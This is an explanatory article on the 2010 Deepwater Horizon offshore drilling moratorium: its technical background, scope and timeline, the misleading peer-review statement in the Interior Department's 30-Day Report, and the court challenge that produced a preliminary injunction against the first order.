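# The Deepwater Horizon drilling moratorium and its early end

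## The blowout and the order to stop drilling

The Deepwater Horizon drilling moratorium suspended new deepwater oil and gas drilling in US federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific from 28 May to 12 October 2010. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered it after a BP well in the Gulf blew out, killing 11 workers and leaking oil for almost three months. He meant the ban to last six months. Companies that serve the drilling industry won a court injunction against the first order, and Salazar replaced that order with a nearly identical one. He then lifted the ban seven weeks early.

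The drilling moratorium has a reputation as a crisis measure that vested interests quickly reversed. People worry that short suspensions of other risky technologies, including AI systems, will be reversed the same way. Whether the moratorium deserves its reputation depends a good deal on what the order covered and how much of its term it ran, two details that are easy to get wrong.

### Drilling from a floating rig

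A crew drills an offshore well, then "completes" it by opening the bottom of the hole to the oil and fitting the equipment that controls the flow, and then the operator produces oil from it. The moratorium targeted the drilling phase. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) explains that phase. It comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate the spill.

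In shallow water a rig can stand on legs on the seabed. In water deeper than a few hundred feet it has to float, and anchors or satellite-guided thrusters hold it in place. A wide steel pipe, the riser, connects the rig to the wellhead on the seafloor. The drill pipe runs down inside the riser with the bit on its end. The crew pumps a dense fluid called drilling mud down the drill pipe and out at the bit. The mud then carries the crushed rock up through the gap around the pipe and returns to the rig for reuse.

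The weight of the mud also keeps oil and gas in the rock from pushing into the hole. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well, which drillers call a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. The crew has to keep the weight between these two limits, which change with depth. Eventually no single weight works for the whole open hole, because mud heavy enough for the bottom would fracture the rock higher up. The crew then stops drilling, lines the hole with steel pipe (casing), cements the casing in place and continues with a smaller bit, so the pipe in a finished well gets narrower with depth.

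Drilling in deep water leaves less room for error. Pressure in the reservoir can exceed 10,000 to 15,000 pounds per square inch, and gas expands as it rises, so ten barrels of it at 5,000 feet can become more than 1,000 at the surface. A crew that notices a kick late may not be able to stop it. Deepwater wells also commonly yield more than 10,000 barrels a day, compared with a few thousand for a good shallow-water well, which is why companies accept the cost of drilling them and why an uncontrolled one does so much damage.

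If the mud fails, the crew relies on the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams on the wellhead. The Deepwater Horizon's was more than five storeys tall and weighed over 300 tons. Some of its parts seal the gap around the drill pipe, which is enough for a routine kick. The last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and shut the well completely. It cannot cut the thick joints where two lengths of pipe screw together, and a ram takes 40 seconds to a minute to close. The crew can trigger it from the rig, an underwater robot can do so at the seabed, and an automatic system is supposed to trigger it if the rig loses its connection to the stack.

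### 20 April 2010

BP's Macondo well lay about 50 miles from shore in 4,992 feet of water. BP designed the well and hired Halliburton to cement it. It rented the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, from Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, for $533,495 a day, or about $1 million a day with fuel and services. Of the 126 people on board on the day of the accident, seven worked for BP and 79 for Transocean.

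By then the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to seal the well and leave it for later. On 19 April Halliburton had pumped cement to the bottom of the well, but it failed to seal off the oil and gas. A pressure test the next day clearly showed the leak, but BP's supervisors and the Transocean crew convinced themselves that the well had passed. They went on replacing the heavy mud with seawater, and at about 8:50 p.m. the column of fluid in the well became too light to hold back the oil and gas. The crew missed further signs of the leak over the following hour. By the time they activated the blowout preventer, oil and gas had passed it and were rushing up the riser. The gas ignited within ten minutes of the crew's first response. Eleven men died, and the rig sank two days later.

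The blind shear ram never sealed the well, and BP had no other ready way to seal it. The Interior Department's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), Salazar's July order renewing the ban, describes the failed attempts. Robots could not close the rams. A containment dome clogged with icy hydrates and became buoyant. A "top kill", in which BP pumped heavy mud into the well, also failed. BP had projected that it could skim and remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but its skimmers averaged the equivalent of fewer than 900.

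BP capped the well on 15 July and sealed it for good on 19 September. Four million barrels of oil flowed out over 87 days, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Deepwater Horizon*. NOAA's *Deepwater Horizon*, from the federal ocean agency, gives a lower figure of about 134 million gallons, or 3.2 million barrels, because it leaves out oil that ships captured at the well. By either figure, this was the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

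In 2011, the National Commission's investigators traced every technical failure to bad management by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, and thought better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout. Salazar did not have this finding, which might have counted against stopping other companies' wells, when he first ordered the ban. Oil was still flowing then, and nobody could examine the blowout preventer because it was still on the seabed. A handful of manufacturers supplied these devices to the whole industry, so a common fault was possible. BP was certainly not alone in being unable to plug a deepwater leak, since other oil companies had been helping for weeks without success.

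### The power to suspend

Oil companies drill in federal waters on leases from the government, under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act. Congress amended the Act in 1978, after a 1969 blowout off Santa Barbara, California, and the Interior Department ("Interior") has since had express authority to make rules for suspending work on a lease. The rules allow a suspension when there is a threat of "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm or damage" to life, property or the environment.

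Suspensions are governed by a regulation, 30 C.F.R. 250.172. It was still in force in January 2025, when the legal publisher FindLaw last updated its copy, *When may the Regional Supervisor grant or direct an SOO or SOP?* (suspension of operations or of production). The regulation lists five grounds for a suspension, some of them routine, such as a court decree or a long delay in getting a permit. Salazar used two of the five, the threat of serious harm and the need to install safety or environmental protection equipment.

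This power is broad, because the official who uses it does not have to show that any particular company broke a rule. Salazar also held that the Act did not oblige Interior to weigh the economic cost of a suspension against the danger, though he did so anyway in the July memorandum and concluded that drilling should stop. The regulator still had to give a reasoned explanation, because US courts can set aside an agency decision that lacks one, and the first order was vulnerable on that point.

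### What the order stopped, and what it left running

The government halted drilling in stages. On 30 April Obama gave Salazar 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed. About a week later Salazar announced a pause on applications for new offshore drilling permits until the report was ready. On 26 May the Center for Biological Diversity (2010), an environmental group, complained that the government had issued 17 drilling permits since the blowout. Interior's spokespeople replied that the pause had only ever covered new wells.

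Salazar delivered the 30-Day Report, *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), on 27 May. Its executive summary recommended a six-month moratorium. Five of the seven outside engineers whom Interior named as reviewers had never reviewed or agreed to that recommendation.

The order followed the next day in the Interior Department's four-paragraph *Suspension of Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) Drilling of New Deepwater Wells* (2010), or May Directive. Salazar directed a six-month suspension of all "pending, current, or approved" drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific. On 30 May the Minerals Management Service, the Interior agency that issued offshore permits, gave practical instructions in its *Notice to Lessees and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2010). The notice defined "deepwater" as anything over 500 feet. Companies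 already drilling had to secure their wells at the next safe opportunity and file a plan for doing so by 5 p.m. on 1 June. Companies that had permits but had not started drilling could not start. With a few exceptions, the agency would not consider new deepwater drilling permits for six months.

Thirty-three wells were in progress when the order came, according to Judge Leslie Southwick's appeals court opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013). The Gulf's deepwater had roughly 4,500 leases at the time, so the freeze on permits affected far more than those 33 wells.

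Salazar used the 500-foot line as shorthand for floating rigs, because his concern was the blowout preventers they use. Drillers switch from rigs on legs to floating ones at roughly that depth. When Salazar reissued the ban on 12 July (the July Directive), he defined it by the blowout preventers instead of the depth. Southwick observed that the ban's scope and substance stayed the same.

The order did not shut down production at any of the Gulf's 3,600 or so oil and gas structures, which accounted for 31% of US oil output. Companies could still repair old wells, inject water or gas to keep up reservoir pressure, complete wells they had already drilled, and close wells safely. BP could keep drilling the two relief wells it needed at Macondo. Shallow-water drilling could also continue, subject to the tougher safety requirements in the Interior Department's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide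 Implementation of Stronger Safety Requirements* (2010), released on 8 June.

The government stopped companies from drilling new deepwater wells, but it did not shut down the Gulf's oil industry. That limit did little to help firms whose whole business was supplying deepwater rigs.

### Who was involved

Those supply firms brought the lawsuit. Hornbeck Offshore, the lead plaintiff, ran a fleet of vessels that supported deepwater exploration and had contracts with nearly all the operators of the 33 wells. About 40 other companies joined it, including the Chouest group, whose vessel, shipyard and shore-support businesses employed over 10,000 people, according to the *Order and Reasons* (2010) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. BP, which had caused the disaster, set up a $100 million charitable fund on 30 July for rig workers struggling because of the ban.

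Louisiana's officials sided with the service companies early. The state sent Interior its concerns about the economic effects, and Senator Mary Landrieu, a Democrat like Obama, called the moratorium "unnecessary, ill-conceived" in July testimony to the National Commission. The quotation appears in *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a copy of the Commission's text kept by IADC, the drilling contractors' trade association. In the July memorandum, Salazar acknowledged that the suspension would have a "serious, negative impact" on rig workers and the people who support them.

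In June 2010 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) replaced the Minerals Management Service as the drilling regulator, and Obama and Salazar chose Michael Bromwich to run it and reform offshore regulation. Bromwich held public forums around the country and reported to Salazar on 1 October. Eleven days later Salazar lifted the ban, citing progress on safety rules, spill response and blowout containment. The Interior Department's announcement, *Salazar: Deepwater Drilling May Resume* (2010), set conditions for drilling. Each operator's chief executive had to certify compliance with the rules, and the operator had to show that it could get containment equipment promptly if a well blew out.

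### Timeline

The ban lasted 137 days, from the May Directive until Interior lifted it. It ended 49 days before its 30 November expiry date, after nearly three quarters of the planned 186 days. The 137 days include a 20-day gap, from 22 June to 12 July, when the injunction barred Interior from enforcing the first order and Interior had not yet issued the second.

Drilling did not resume as soon as the ban ended. BOEMRE (2011) announced the first new deepwater permit on 28 February 2011, for a well that Noble Energy had begun four days before the blowout and suspended on 12 June. The permit let Noble drill around the plugs it had set when it stopped.

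| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April 2010 | The Macondo well blows out; 11 workers die |
| 22 April | The Deepwater Horizon sinks |
| 30 April | Obama orders a 30-day safety review |
| Early May | Salazar pauses permits for new offshore wells |
| 27 May | Salazar delivers the 30-Day Report |
| 28 May | Salazar issues the May Directive |
| 30 May | The Minerals Management Service notifies leaseholders |
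| 7 June | Hornbeck and about 40 other companies sue |
| 22 June | The district court grants a preliminary injunction |
| 8 July | The appeals court refuses to put the injunction on hold |
| 12 July | Salazar rescinds the May Directive and issues the July Directive, to run until 30 November |
| 15 July | BP caps the well |
| 19 September | BP kills the well |
| 30 September | Interior issues new drilling safety rules |
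| 12 October | Salazar lifts the ban |
| 28 February 2011 | BOEMRE approves the first new deepwater permit |

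## What government papers show about how the ban was decided

The Interior Department justified the moratorium twice. In May 2010 Salazar issued a four-paragraph order that relied on a safety report his staff and the White House had finished in the early hours of the previous day. In July he issued more than 20 pages of reasons for much the same ban. These papers, and the later inquiries into them, show fairly clearly who did what and when, but much less about why.

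### Four weeks to write a report

On 30 April, Obama asked for a report on offshore safety within 30 days, and Salazar gave the job to his counselor, Steve Black. Much of the inside account comes from Black's interview with investigators, summarised in the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010). An inspector general investigates a department from within but is supposed to be independent of its head.

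Black's team included scientists and engineers from Interior and the Department of Energy. It worked closely with the staff of Carol Browner, Obama's assistant for energy and climate change. Black also wanted outside experts to check the recommendations. A member of the National Academy of Engineering gave him seven names, and all seven agreed to help. Black added reviewers from industry and universities. The outside experts commented on the recommendations in writing and by phone, but didn't write any of the report.

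*Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf* contains 22 recommendations, most of them technical. One would require two sets of blind shear rams in each blowout preventer, at least four feet apart, so that a pipe or tool lying across one set would not keep both from working. Another would make crews verify new safeguards before replacing the heavy mud in a well, the step at which the Macondo crew lost control. The Interior Department could order some changes immediately, while others needed new regulations.

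The last conference call with the reviewers took place on 24 or 25 May (the records give different dates). Black's assistant had emailed them the draft that morning, and it was the first time they had seen the whole report.

Salazar had sent Obama a decision memorandum recommending a six-month moratorium on current deepwater drilling. They met on the evening of 25 May, and Obama wanted to "sleep on" the idea. Salazar therefore told Black to draft two executive summaries, one with the moratorium and one without. The next morning he told Black to work with Browner's staff on the version with the moratorium.

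Few people at the Minerals Management Service, the drilling regulator that would have to enforce the ban, seem to have known about the recommendation in advance. Its director, Elizabeth Birnbaum, told investigators that she learned of it only when her deputy brought her the report to sign off. Salazar asked for her resignation, and she left on 27 May, the day the report came out, though she did not think the moratorium had anything to do with her departure.

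### The overnight edit

Black emailed Interior's draft of the executive summary to the White House at 11:38 p.m. on 26 May. The draft began with the moratorium, then listed the safety recommendations, then said that outside experts had peer-reviewed the recommendations. Because that statement came right after the list, it clearly referred to the safety measures.

Browner thought the draft did not summarise the recommendations and their timetables well enough, so her staff rewrote parts of it. At 2:13 a.m. one of them sent back two similar versions, both of which put the peer-review statement straight after the moratorium. The published summary kept this order, with the safety measures first, then the moratorium, then the peer-review statement, which reads, "The recommendations contained in this report have been peer-reviewed by seven experts." Anyone who had just read Salazar's recommendation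 to stop drilling would assume that the experts had reviewed that too.

Black read the final version and saw nothing wrong with it. He told investigators that he had understood "recommendations" to mean the 22 in the body of the report, which does not discuss the moratorium. Salazar, who thought the peer review was important, had asked him to stress it. Interior officials had formally approved the report and the draft summary, but the final summary did not go through the same process.

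Obama and Salazar had decided on the ban before the edit, and Browner's staff were working on how to present it. The edit made the decision look better supported than it was and gave opponents something specific to criticize. The judge who heard the companies' lawsuit noted the edit.

### What the experts had agreed to

Around 1 June, eight of the reviewers protested in a letter to Louisiana's governor and members of Congress, *Our Views Are Not Appropriately Represented* (Arnold, Bea, Baugh and colleagues, 2010). They broadly supported the safety recommendations but rejected what they called a "blanket moratorium". They argued that a highly improbable chain of human errors and equipment failures had caused the blowout, that stopping everyone's drilling would not measurably reduce the risk, and that it might do more lasting economic harm than the spill. They pointed out that the industry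 had drilled more than 2,000 wells in over 1,000 feet of water on the US outer continental shelf, and that the only other major offshore drilling spill had come from a shallow-water platform 41 years earlier.

The signatories did not oppose every kind of ban, though some of them ran companies that served the oil industry, so one might discount their opinion a little. The draft they had reviewed, which their letter quotes, already contained a six-month moratorium on permits for new exploratory wells in at least 1,000 feet of water. Crews on the 33 wells in progress would have paused only long enough to test their blowout preventers and the barriers inside the wells. Arnold and colleagues accepted this version, partly to assure the public that "something tangible is being done".

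The published recommendation went further, covering new wells drilled from any floating rig, exploratory or not, and stopping work on the 33 wells for six months.

The usual story that Interior attached the experts' names to a ban they knew nothing about is therefore not quite right. The letter is also hard to reconcile with what some witnesses told the Interior Department Office of Inspector General. Black's assistant said that nobody on the final call discussed a six-month moratorium, and a reviewer from the University of California said that nobody had discussed the proposed moratorium with the reviewers before publication. Black recalled some discussion of the "parameters" of a possible moratorium. Perhaps the draft that reviewers received that morning included the milder version, but hardly anyone mentioned it. Either way, the reviewers had not agreed to the version that Salazar adopted.

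The papers do not explain why he chose the stricter version. But Black's account suggests that the change began at Interior rather than with the overnight edit, since Salazar's memorandum to Obama already recommended a moratorium on current drilling.

Interior wrote to the reviewers on 3 June, acknowledging that it had not asked them to comment on the moratorium, and Salazar apologised to them by phone and in person later that month. But the online version of the report still had the misleading passage when the Inspector General's findings came out in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading*.

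### Haste or intent

Two Louisiana Republicans, Senator David Vitter and Representative Steve Scalise, asked the Inspector General on 16 June to investigate. On 8 November, four weeks after the ban ended, the Inspector General concluded that the White House edit had created the false impression of peer review. Every Interior official the investigators interviewed denied intending to mislead, and Black blamed the rush to finish.

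The investigators also spoke to three of the experts. All three believed it had been a mistake, though one added that he did not really know. Two of them still objected to the way Interior had made the decision. One said the department should have sought expert review before deciding on a blanket ban. The other asked why it had sought peer review for the safety recommendations but not for something as far-reaching as a general halt to drilling.

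Mary Kendall, the acting Inspector General, sent Salazar the findings with a covering memorandum. In *Report of Investigation*, Kendall (2010) told him that Interior had "not definitively violated" the Information Quality Act, a law on the accuracy of information that federal agencies publish. One of her reasons was that Interior had apologised and publicly clarified what the experts had reviewed.

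House Republicans were not satisfied with Kendall's investigation, and after they took control of the House in 2011, they spent two years investigating it. The Republican majority's staff wrote the House Committee on Natural Resources' *Holding Interior Watchdog Accountable* (2013), which the committee never formally adopted. The report is openly hostile to Kendall, but it quotes extensively from her office's internal emails, some of which are awkward for her.

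In July 2010 the lead investigator, Richard Larrabee, wanted to search the emails of everyone at Interior who had worked on the summary, but his managers refused. He eventually received emails that Black himself had supplied, and Kendall deleted a sentence from the draft findings stating that her office could not verify that those emails were complete. Larrabee also recommended interviewing Joe Aldy, one of the White House officials who had edited the summary. Kendall's office raised the request with Interior's deputy secretary, who consulted White House lawyers, but the interview never took place.

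Kendall also had a conflict of interest. She sat on an Interior safety board whose members received drafts of the 30-Day Report, and she was invited to a call with the peer reviewers. She denied that this compromised her independence and said she had no part in writing the report.

After the findings came out, Larrabee wrote to a colleague, "I truly believe the editing WAS intentional", and blamed an overzealous White House aide. His opinion deserves some weight because he had read the emails between Black and the White House. But in September he had written that only interviews with White House staff could settle the question, and he never got those interviews.

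Politicians in both parties claimed more than the investigators had found. Representative Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, told the trade journalist Snow that the Inspector General had found the ban to be "driven by politics and not by science" (*Interior IG traces deepwater ban peer review misunderstanding*, 2010), but the findings contain no such conclusion. At a 2012 hearing, Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called the episode a "copy-and-paste mistake" and said the investigators had found no evidence of wrongdoing (transcript in House Committee on Natural Resources, *Oversight of the Actions, Independence and Accountability of the Acting Inspector General*, 2013).

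Kendall herself was more cautious. The House Committee on Natural Resources (2012), in a letter demanding documents from Salazar, quotes her as having been "unable to independently conclude" whether the implication was deliberate. Interior was then still withholding 13 of her office's documents from the committee.

Haste seems the more likely explanation. The editing happened in the middle of the night, and moving the moratorium from the top of the summary to below the safety measures would have been enough to cause the problem. An editor might naturally make that change to help the safety measures stand out. But someone who wanted to mislead readers could have made the same change, and the published emails and drafts don't show which motive was behind it.

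### From 1,000 feet to 500

The depth limit also changed, and Interior did not explain the change at the time. The draft the experts reviewed set the limit at 1,000 feet, and the 30-Day Report defined deepwater in the same way. Salazar's published recommendation referred to floating rigs and gave no depth, nor did the May Directive give one. A 500-foot limit first appeared on 30 May, in the notice to leaseholders. Black later described the difference as "a little disconnect".

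Salazar explained in a footnote to the July Directive that the 500-foot line corresponded to floating drilling rigs, while 1,000 feet is roughly where companies start using floating platforms to produce oil. Interior used both figures, and several others, for different purposes.

Officials probably decided to stop floating rigs and then set a water depth to match. But Interior took six weeks to explain this, and until then a company with a well in 700 feet of water could read the 30-Day Report and reasonably wonder why it had to stop.

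### The fuller case in July

The May Directive contains very little argument. Salazar called the blowout "new evidence of the serious risks" of deepwater drilling. He cited the 30-Day Report and "further evaluation of the issue", and found that the two legal grounds for a suspension applied. He did not explain why every deepwater well posed a serious threat, or why the suspension should last six months. Two days later, in the Interior Department's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Safe, Six-Month Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), he said the six months would give Interior time to bring in new safety requirements and the presidential commission time to finish its work.

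After the court blocked that order, Salazar wrote a much longer one. In a question-and-answer sheet that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill new moratorium explained* (2010), Interior described the new order as "a new decision by the Secretary" based on new evidence.

| | May Directive | July Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four paragraphs | More than 20 pages |
| Drilling safety | A general finding of serious risk and a need for new equipment | Specific weaknesses in blowout preventers, testing and regulation |
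| Containing a blowout | Nothing | The industry's inability to stop a deepwater blowout |
| Spill response | Nothing | A shortage of ships and equipment for a second spill |
| Economic cost | Nothing | A comparison with the cost of another major spill |
| Alternatives | None | Three, with reasons for rejecting each |
| Reasons for the length | None | New rules, investigations, hurricane season and work on the Macondo well |
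| Early end | No provision | Possible if the regulator showed enough progress on safety, containment and response |

Salazar called drilling safety, containment and spill response each a "strong, independent rationale" for the pause.

He had better evidence on drilling safety than in May. After the blowout, the regulator required extra tests of the blowout preventers on BP's two relief wells, and the tests revealed unexpected problems. Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey, reported that nobody had tested the automatic trigger, or "dead man" switch, at sea before. Inspectors found no violations on 27 of the 29 deepwater rigs they visited after the blowout, but Salazar pointed out that the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its most recent inspections.

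Salazar could point to almost three months of failure to contain the Macondo well, and oil executives had admitted to Congress that the industry was unprepared for a deepwater blowout. He wanted a workable containment plan but did not insist that companies build a complete system before drilling again.

The argument about spill response depended most on timing. The response to BP's spill was using so many ships and skimmers that very few might have been left for a second spill. The Coast Guard had concluded that there were not enough skimming vessels even for the first. At a meeting with Interior on 28 June, Neil Duffin of ExxonMobil said, "we don't have capacity to deal with additional spills right now". Bad weather could reduce capacity further, as it did when waves from Tropical Storm Alex forced all 510 skimmers back to shore. In early July the shortage was a good reason to stop drilling,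 but it would become a weaker one as BP brought its well under control. BP capped the well three days after Salazar signed the order.

A court exhibit, *Key Assertions from the Secretary's Decision Memorandum of July 12, 2010*, gives an idea of how much of this was new. It matches Salazar's main claims to the records behind them, and separates those Interior considered for both orders from those it considered only in July. Interior considered all the records on spill response, faults in other companies' blowout preventers and the economic comparison only in July. It considered two records on containment, a BP briefing and an email from another oil company, for both orders.

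In its apology to the experts on 3 June, before anyone had sued, Interior had already cited the need for better ways to control a runaway well as a reason for the ban. The relief-well tests and much of the testimony to Congress came after the May order. It therefore goes too far to say that Interior invented its reasons after losing in court, though Salazar had much less evidence on file when he issued the May order than he did in July.

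His weakest argument was economic. He compared the cost of the suspension with the cost of another disaster like Macondo, "if one were to occur", but he should have given that cost less weight because the disaster might not happen. In purely economic terms, the ban was worthwhile only if it cost less than another spill would, multiplied by how much the ban reduced the chance of one.

Neither order contains an estimate of that chance, but the experts' figures allow a very rough one. One such blowout in about 2,000 deepwater wells implies a chance of around 1 in 60 that one of the 33 wells in progress would blow out. If the ban had removed that risk entirely, stopping those wells would have been justified only if a second spill cost about 60 times as much as the ban. The true figure could be quite different. The relief-well tests suggested that blowout preventers were less reliable than people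 had assumed, and a second spill that summer might have been unusually destructive. But the ban mostly delayed wells, so it reduced the risk only to the extent that companies would later drill them more safely.

Salazar also considered and rejected three alternatives: letting drilling continue under the new safety requirements, allowing lower-risk wells to restart once they met set criteria, and adopting the industry's own list of low-risk drilling. He thought there were too many unanswered questions to decide which wells were safe enough, although Interior had a staff memorandum that rated drilling activities by relative risk. The limited ban that the experts had accepted in May was not among these alternatives. Neither order addresses the experts' main technical objection, that testing the 33 wells and letting them continue would have been about as safe as stopping them for six months.

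Salazar chose 30 November as the end date because it was the last day of hurricane season and gave Interior time to write emergency rules. It also left time for Michael Bromwich, the new head of the drilling regulator, to report by 31 October on safety, containment and spill response. The July order let Salazar lift the ban sooner if Bromwich could show that companies had dealt with these problems to an "acceptable margin of safety", or extend it if investigators found serious new risks. Salazar used the option to end the ban early three months later.

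## The court challenge and what it changed

Salazar wrote the longer July order because a judge had blocked the short one from May. The companies that sued him won their injunction in 15 days, but it doesn't seem to have returned any rigs to work, and Salazar had a new ban in force within three weeks of it. The companies' quick win in court is probably a large part of why people remember the ban as something the industry overturned.

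### Who sued, and who stayed out

Hornbeck Offshore sued on 7 June 2010 in the federal district court in New Orleans, and most of the other plaintiffs joined two days later. These companies built, repaired, crewed and supplied the vessels that serve deepwater rigs, but none held a lease to drill in the Gulf. Judge Martin Feldman, who heard the case, put their combined workforce at more than 11,875 people.

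The oil companies that did hold leases left the court challenge to others. Holly Doremus, a professor of environmental law at Berkeley, thought it would have been "politically risky, to put it mildly" for a leaseholder to announce that it wanted to start a new deepwater well. Congress was then deciding what new limits to put on Gulf drilling, she noted in Legal Planet's *Stay denied in appeal of offshore moratorium decision* (2010).

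The service companies also had more to lose from a delay. An oil company with a suspended well could still sell the oil later, but the owner of a supply ship could not recover the income lost while it sat idle. And leaseholders would need permits from the same regulator for years to come, which probably made them reluctant to sue it.

Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, filed a brief supporting the companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed another when the case went to appeal (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit*, 2010). Five environmental groups, including the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, joined the case on Interior's side.

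Interior's lawyers first tried to have the case thrown out. In the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, they questioned whether companies without leases could challenge the ban. They also pointed out that the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act generally requires 60 days' notice before a suit under it. That requirement would have kept the companies out of court until August, when almost half the ban would have been over. Feldman decided that the notice rule did not apply because the companies were really suing under a different law, the Administrative Procedure Act.

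### The two legal tests

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained what this means in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety rules. An agency normally fails the test if it:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem;
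- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence; or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expert judgment.

The agency has to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The judge may not ask whether the choice was the best one, and should uphold a badly written decision if the reasoning is clear enough to follow. But the agency has to rely on the material it had when it decided, and its lawyers can't defend the decision with reasons they thought of later.

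A full lawsuit could easily have outlasted a six-month ban. The companies therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the ban while the case went on. To get one, they had to show four things:

1. They were substantially likely to win the case in the end.
2. They faced a substantial threat of irreparable injury without the injunction.
3. That injury outweighed any harm the injunction would do to Interior.
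4. The injunction would not damage the public interest.

Losing money does not usually count as irreparable injury, because a court can award compensation later. The companies relied on an exception for losses that are very hard to value.

Both tests favored the government in principle, because judges are supposed to defer to agencies on the merits and to treat a preliminary injunction as an extraordinary remedy.

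### Feldman's ruling of 22 June

Feldman held a hearing on 21 June and granted the injunction the next day in a 22-page opinion. He called the ban "blanket, generic, indeed punitive" and objected that nothing in the 30-Day Report, the May Directive or the notice to leaseholders explained why one company's blowout justified stopping everyone else's deepwater drilling for six months. The report did not analyze the danger from the 33 wells in progress or include a timetable showing why the new safety measures needed half a year. Feldman did not dispute the report's safety recommendations.

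"Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because aviation regulators sometimes ground every aircraft of one model when a crash raises doubts about a part they share, and deepwater rigs share the same few designs of blowout preventer. Interior had also given Feldman some evidence that the problem went beyond one rig. In one study, the shear rams on three of the six rigs tested failed to cut their sample of pipe at 3,000 pounds per square inch. In a follow-up with 214 pipe samples, 7.5% of the attempts failed below that pressure. Feldman found it "incomprehensible" that such results could support a conclusion about equipment at 500 feet. But these rams are a crew's last resort in a blowout, and evidence that they often fail on other companies' rigs is surely a reason to worry about those rigs.

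Interior's main difficulty was that its lawyers were making this argument in June when Salazar hadn't made it himself in May. The lawyers replied that no law required him to write formal findings as long as his reasons could be found in the documents he had considered, and that courts give agencies extra leeway in an emergency. They submitted sworn statements describing those documents from Steve Black and from David Hayes, Interior's deputy secretary. The full record was not yet ready, so Feldman was judging Interior's reasoning before he had seen all the documents behind it.

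He also criticized the mismatch between the report's 1,000-foot threshold and the notice's 500-foot one. He seems to have asked for too much here. The report's summary had recommended stopping floating rigs, and Interior had supplied an industry presentation showing that drillers use them beyond 500 feet. It also explained why rigs that stand on the seabed are safer, partly because their blowout preventers sit at the surface. Interior should have put this in the notice, but a reader with the presentation could work out why the notice used 500 feet.

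Feldman's complaint about alternatives was much stronger. *State Farm* itself was decided on an agency's failure to consider an obvious alternative. He thought Interior could have suspended each rig only until it met the new safety rules, since the department's own regulations allow it to suspend all or part of a single lease. Interior's lawyers answered that the ban was already limited because it exempted shallow water and existing production and was set to last six months, when the rules permit suspensions of up to five years. The ban could have been harsher, but that did not show that Salazar had considered anything milder. The outside experts had accepted a milder version only days before he issued the order.

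Feldman did not base his ruling on the misleading peer-review statement, but he wrote that Interior's explanation of it "abuses reason, common sense, and the text at issue". His distrust of that explanation probably made him less generous about gaps elsewhere in the department's reasoning.

### How much harm, and to whom

On irreparable injury, Feldman thought it "only a matter of time" before the ban caused further losses of business, jobs and livelihoods. He expected the damage to spread through the region as suppliers lost work and rigs left for other countries. His separate order lists harms to the plaintiffs that he considered impossible to calculate, such as the lost useful life of their vessels and the breakup of crews who had worked together for years.

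There was little proof of actual losses at that point. U.S. Department of the Interior lawyers counted one Hornbeck customer that intended to end its contract and three vessels belonging to other plaintiffs that had already lost their contracts. Two of those vessels had found no new work. The lawyers also produced a statement to investors that Hornbeck had dated 4 June, three days before it sued. Hornbeck estimated that about 35% of its revenue came from vessels supporting deepwater drilling in the Gulf, but it told investors that it expected enough cash to meet its needs for the rest of the year and was "reasonably optimistic" about finding other work. It also believed that customers could not validly use the ban to cancel its nine long-term charters for such vessels.

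Companies tend to give investors a much more optimistic account of their business than they give judges, and the truth here was probably somewhere in between. Interior also exaggerated when its lawyers argued that the 33 wells amounted to less than 1% of the Gulf's oil and gas structures. Most of those structures were producing oil rather than drilling for it, so they offered little work to a drilling company.

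Feldman dealt briefly with the other two parts of the injunction test, which he decided largely on the basis that the companies would probably win. He accepted that a properly reasoned suspension might outweigh the harm to the companies and the public. But because this one was probably invalid, he thought it could not justify its effect on them, the region and the country's energy supply.

Oil was still pouring out of the Macondo well, and Interior had warned that a second blowout could overwhelm the response to the first. Feldman mentioned the strain on Interior's resources only to call it "a disturbing admission by this Administration", and he never weighed the harm a second spill might do. In *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* (2010), Cynthia Drew, a law professor at the University of Miami, criticized him for considering mainly the economic harm to the public and not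 the environmental harm. Her criticism was fair, since the test required him to consider both.

She also faulted Feldman for not citing *Chevron*, the 1984 Supreme Court decision (overruled in 2024) that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This criticism seems less fair, because Feldman ruled that Salazar hadn't explained his decision and did not rule on what the statute allowed.

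Doremus went further and called the ruling "clearly wrong". On Legal Planet she argued that the blowout, and BP's failure to stop the leak for more than 80 days, were compelling evidence that deepwater drilling threatened serious harm. Until someone knew what had gone wrong, nobody could say that other wells were safe. This is a good argument for a ban but a weaker defence of the May Directive, because Salazar had included almost none of it there. Feldman was probably right that the directive was too thinly explained, but he was probably too quick to conclude that Interior should stop enforcing it during an oil spill.

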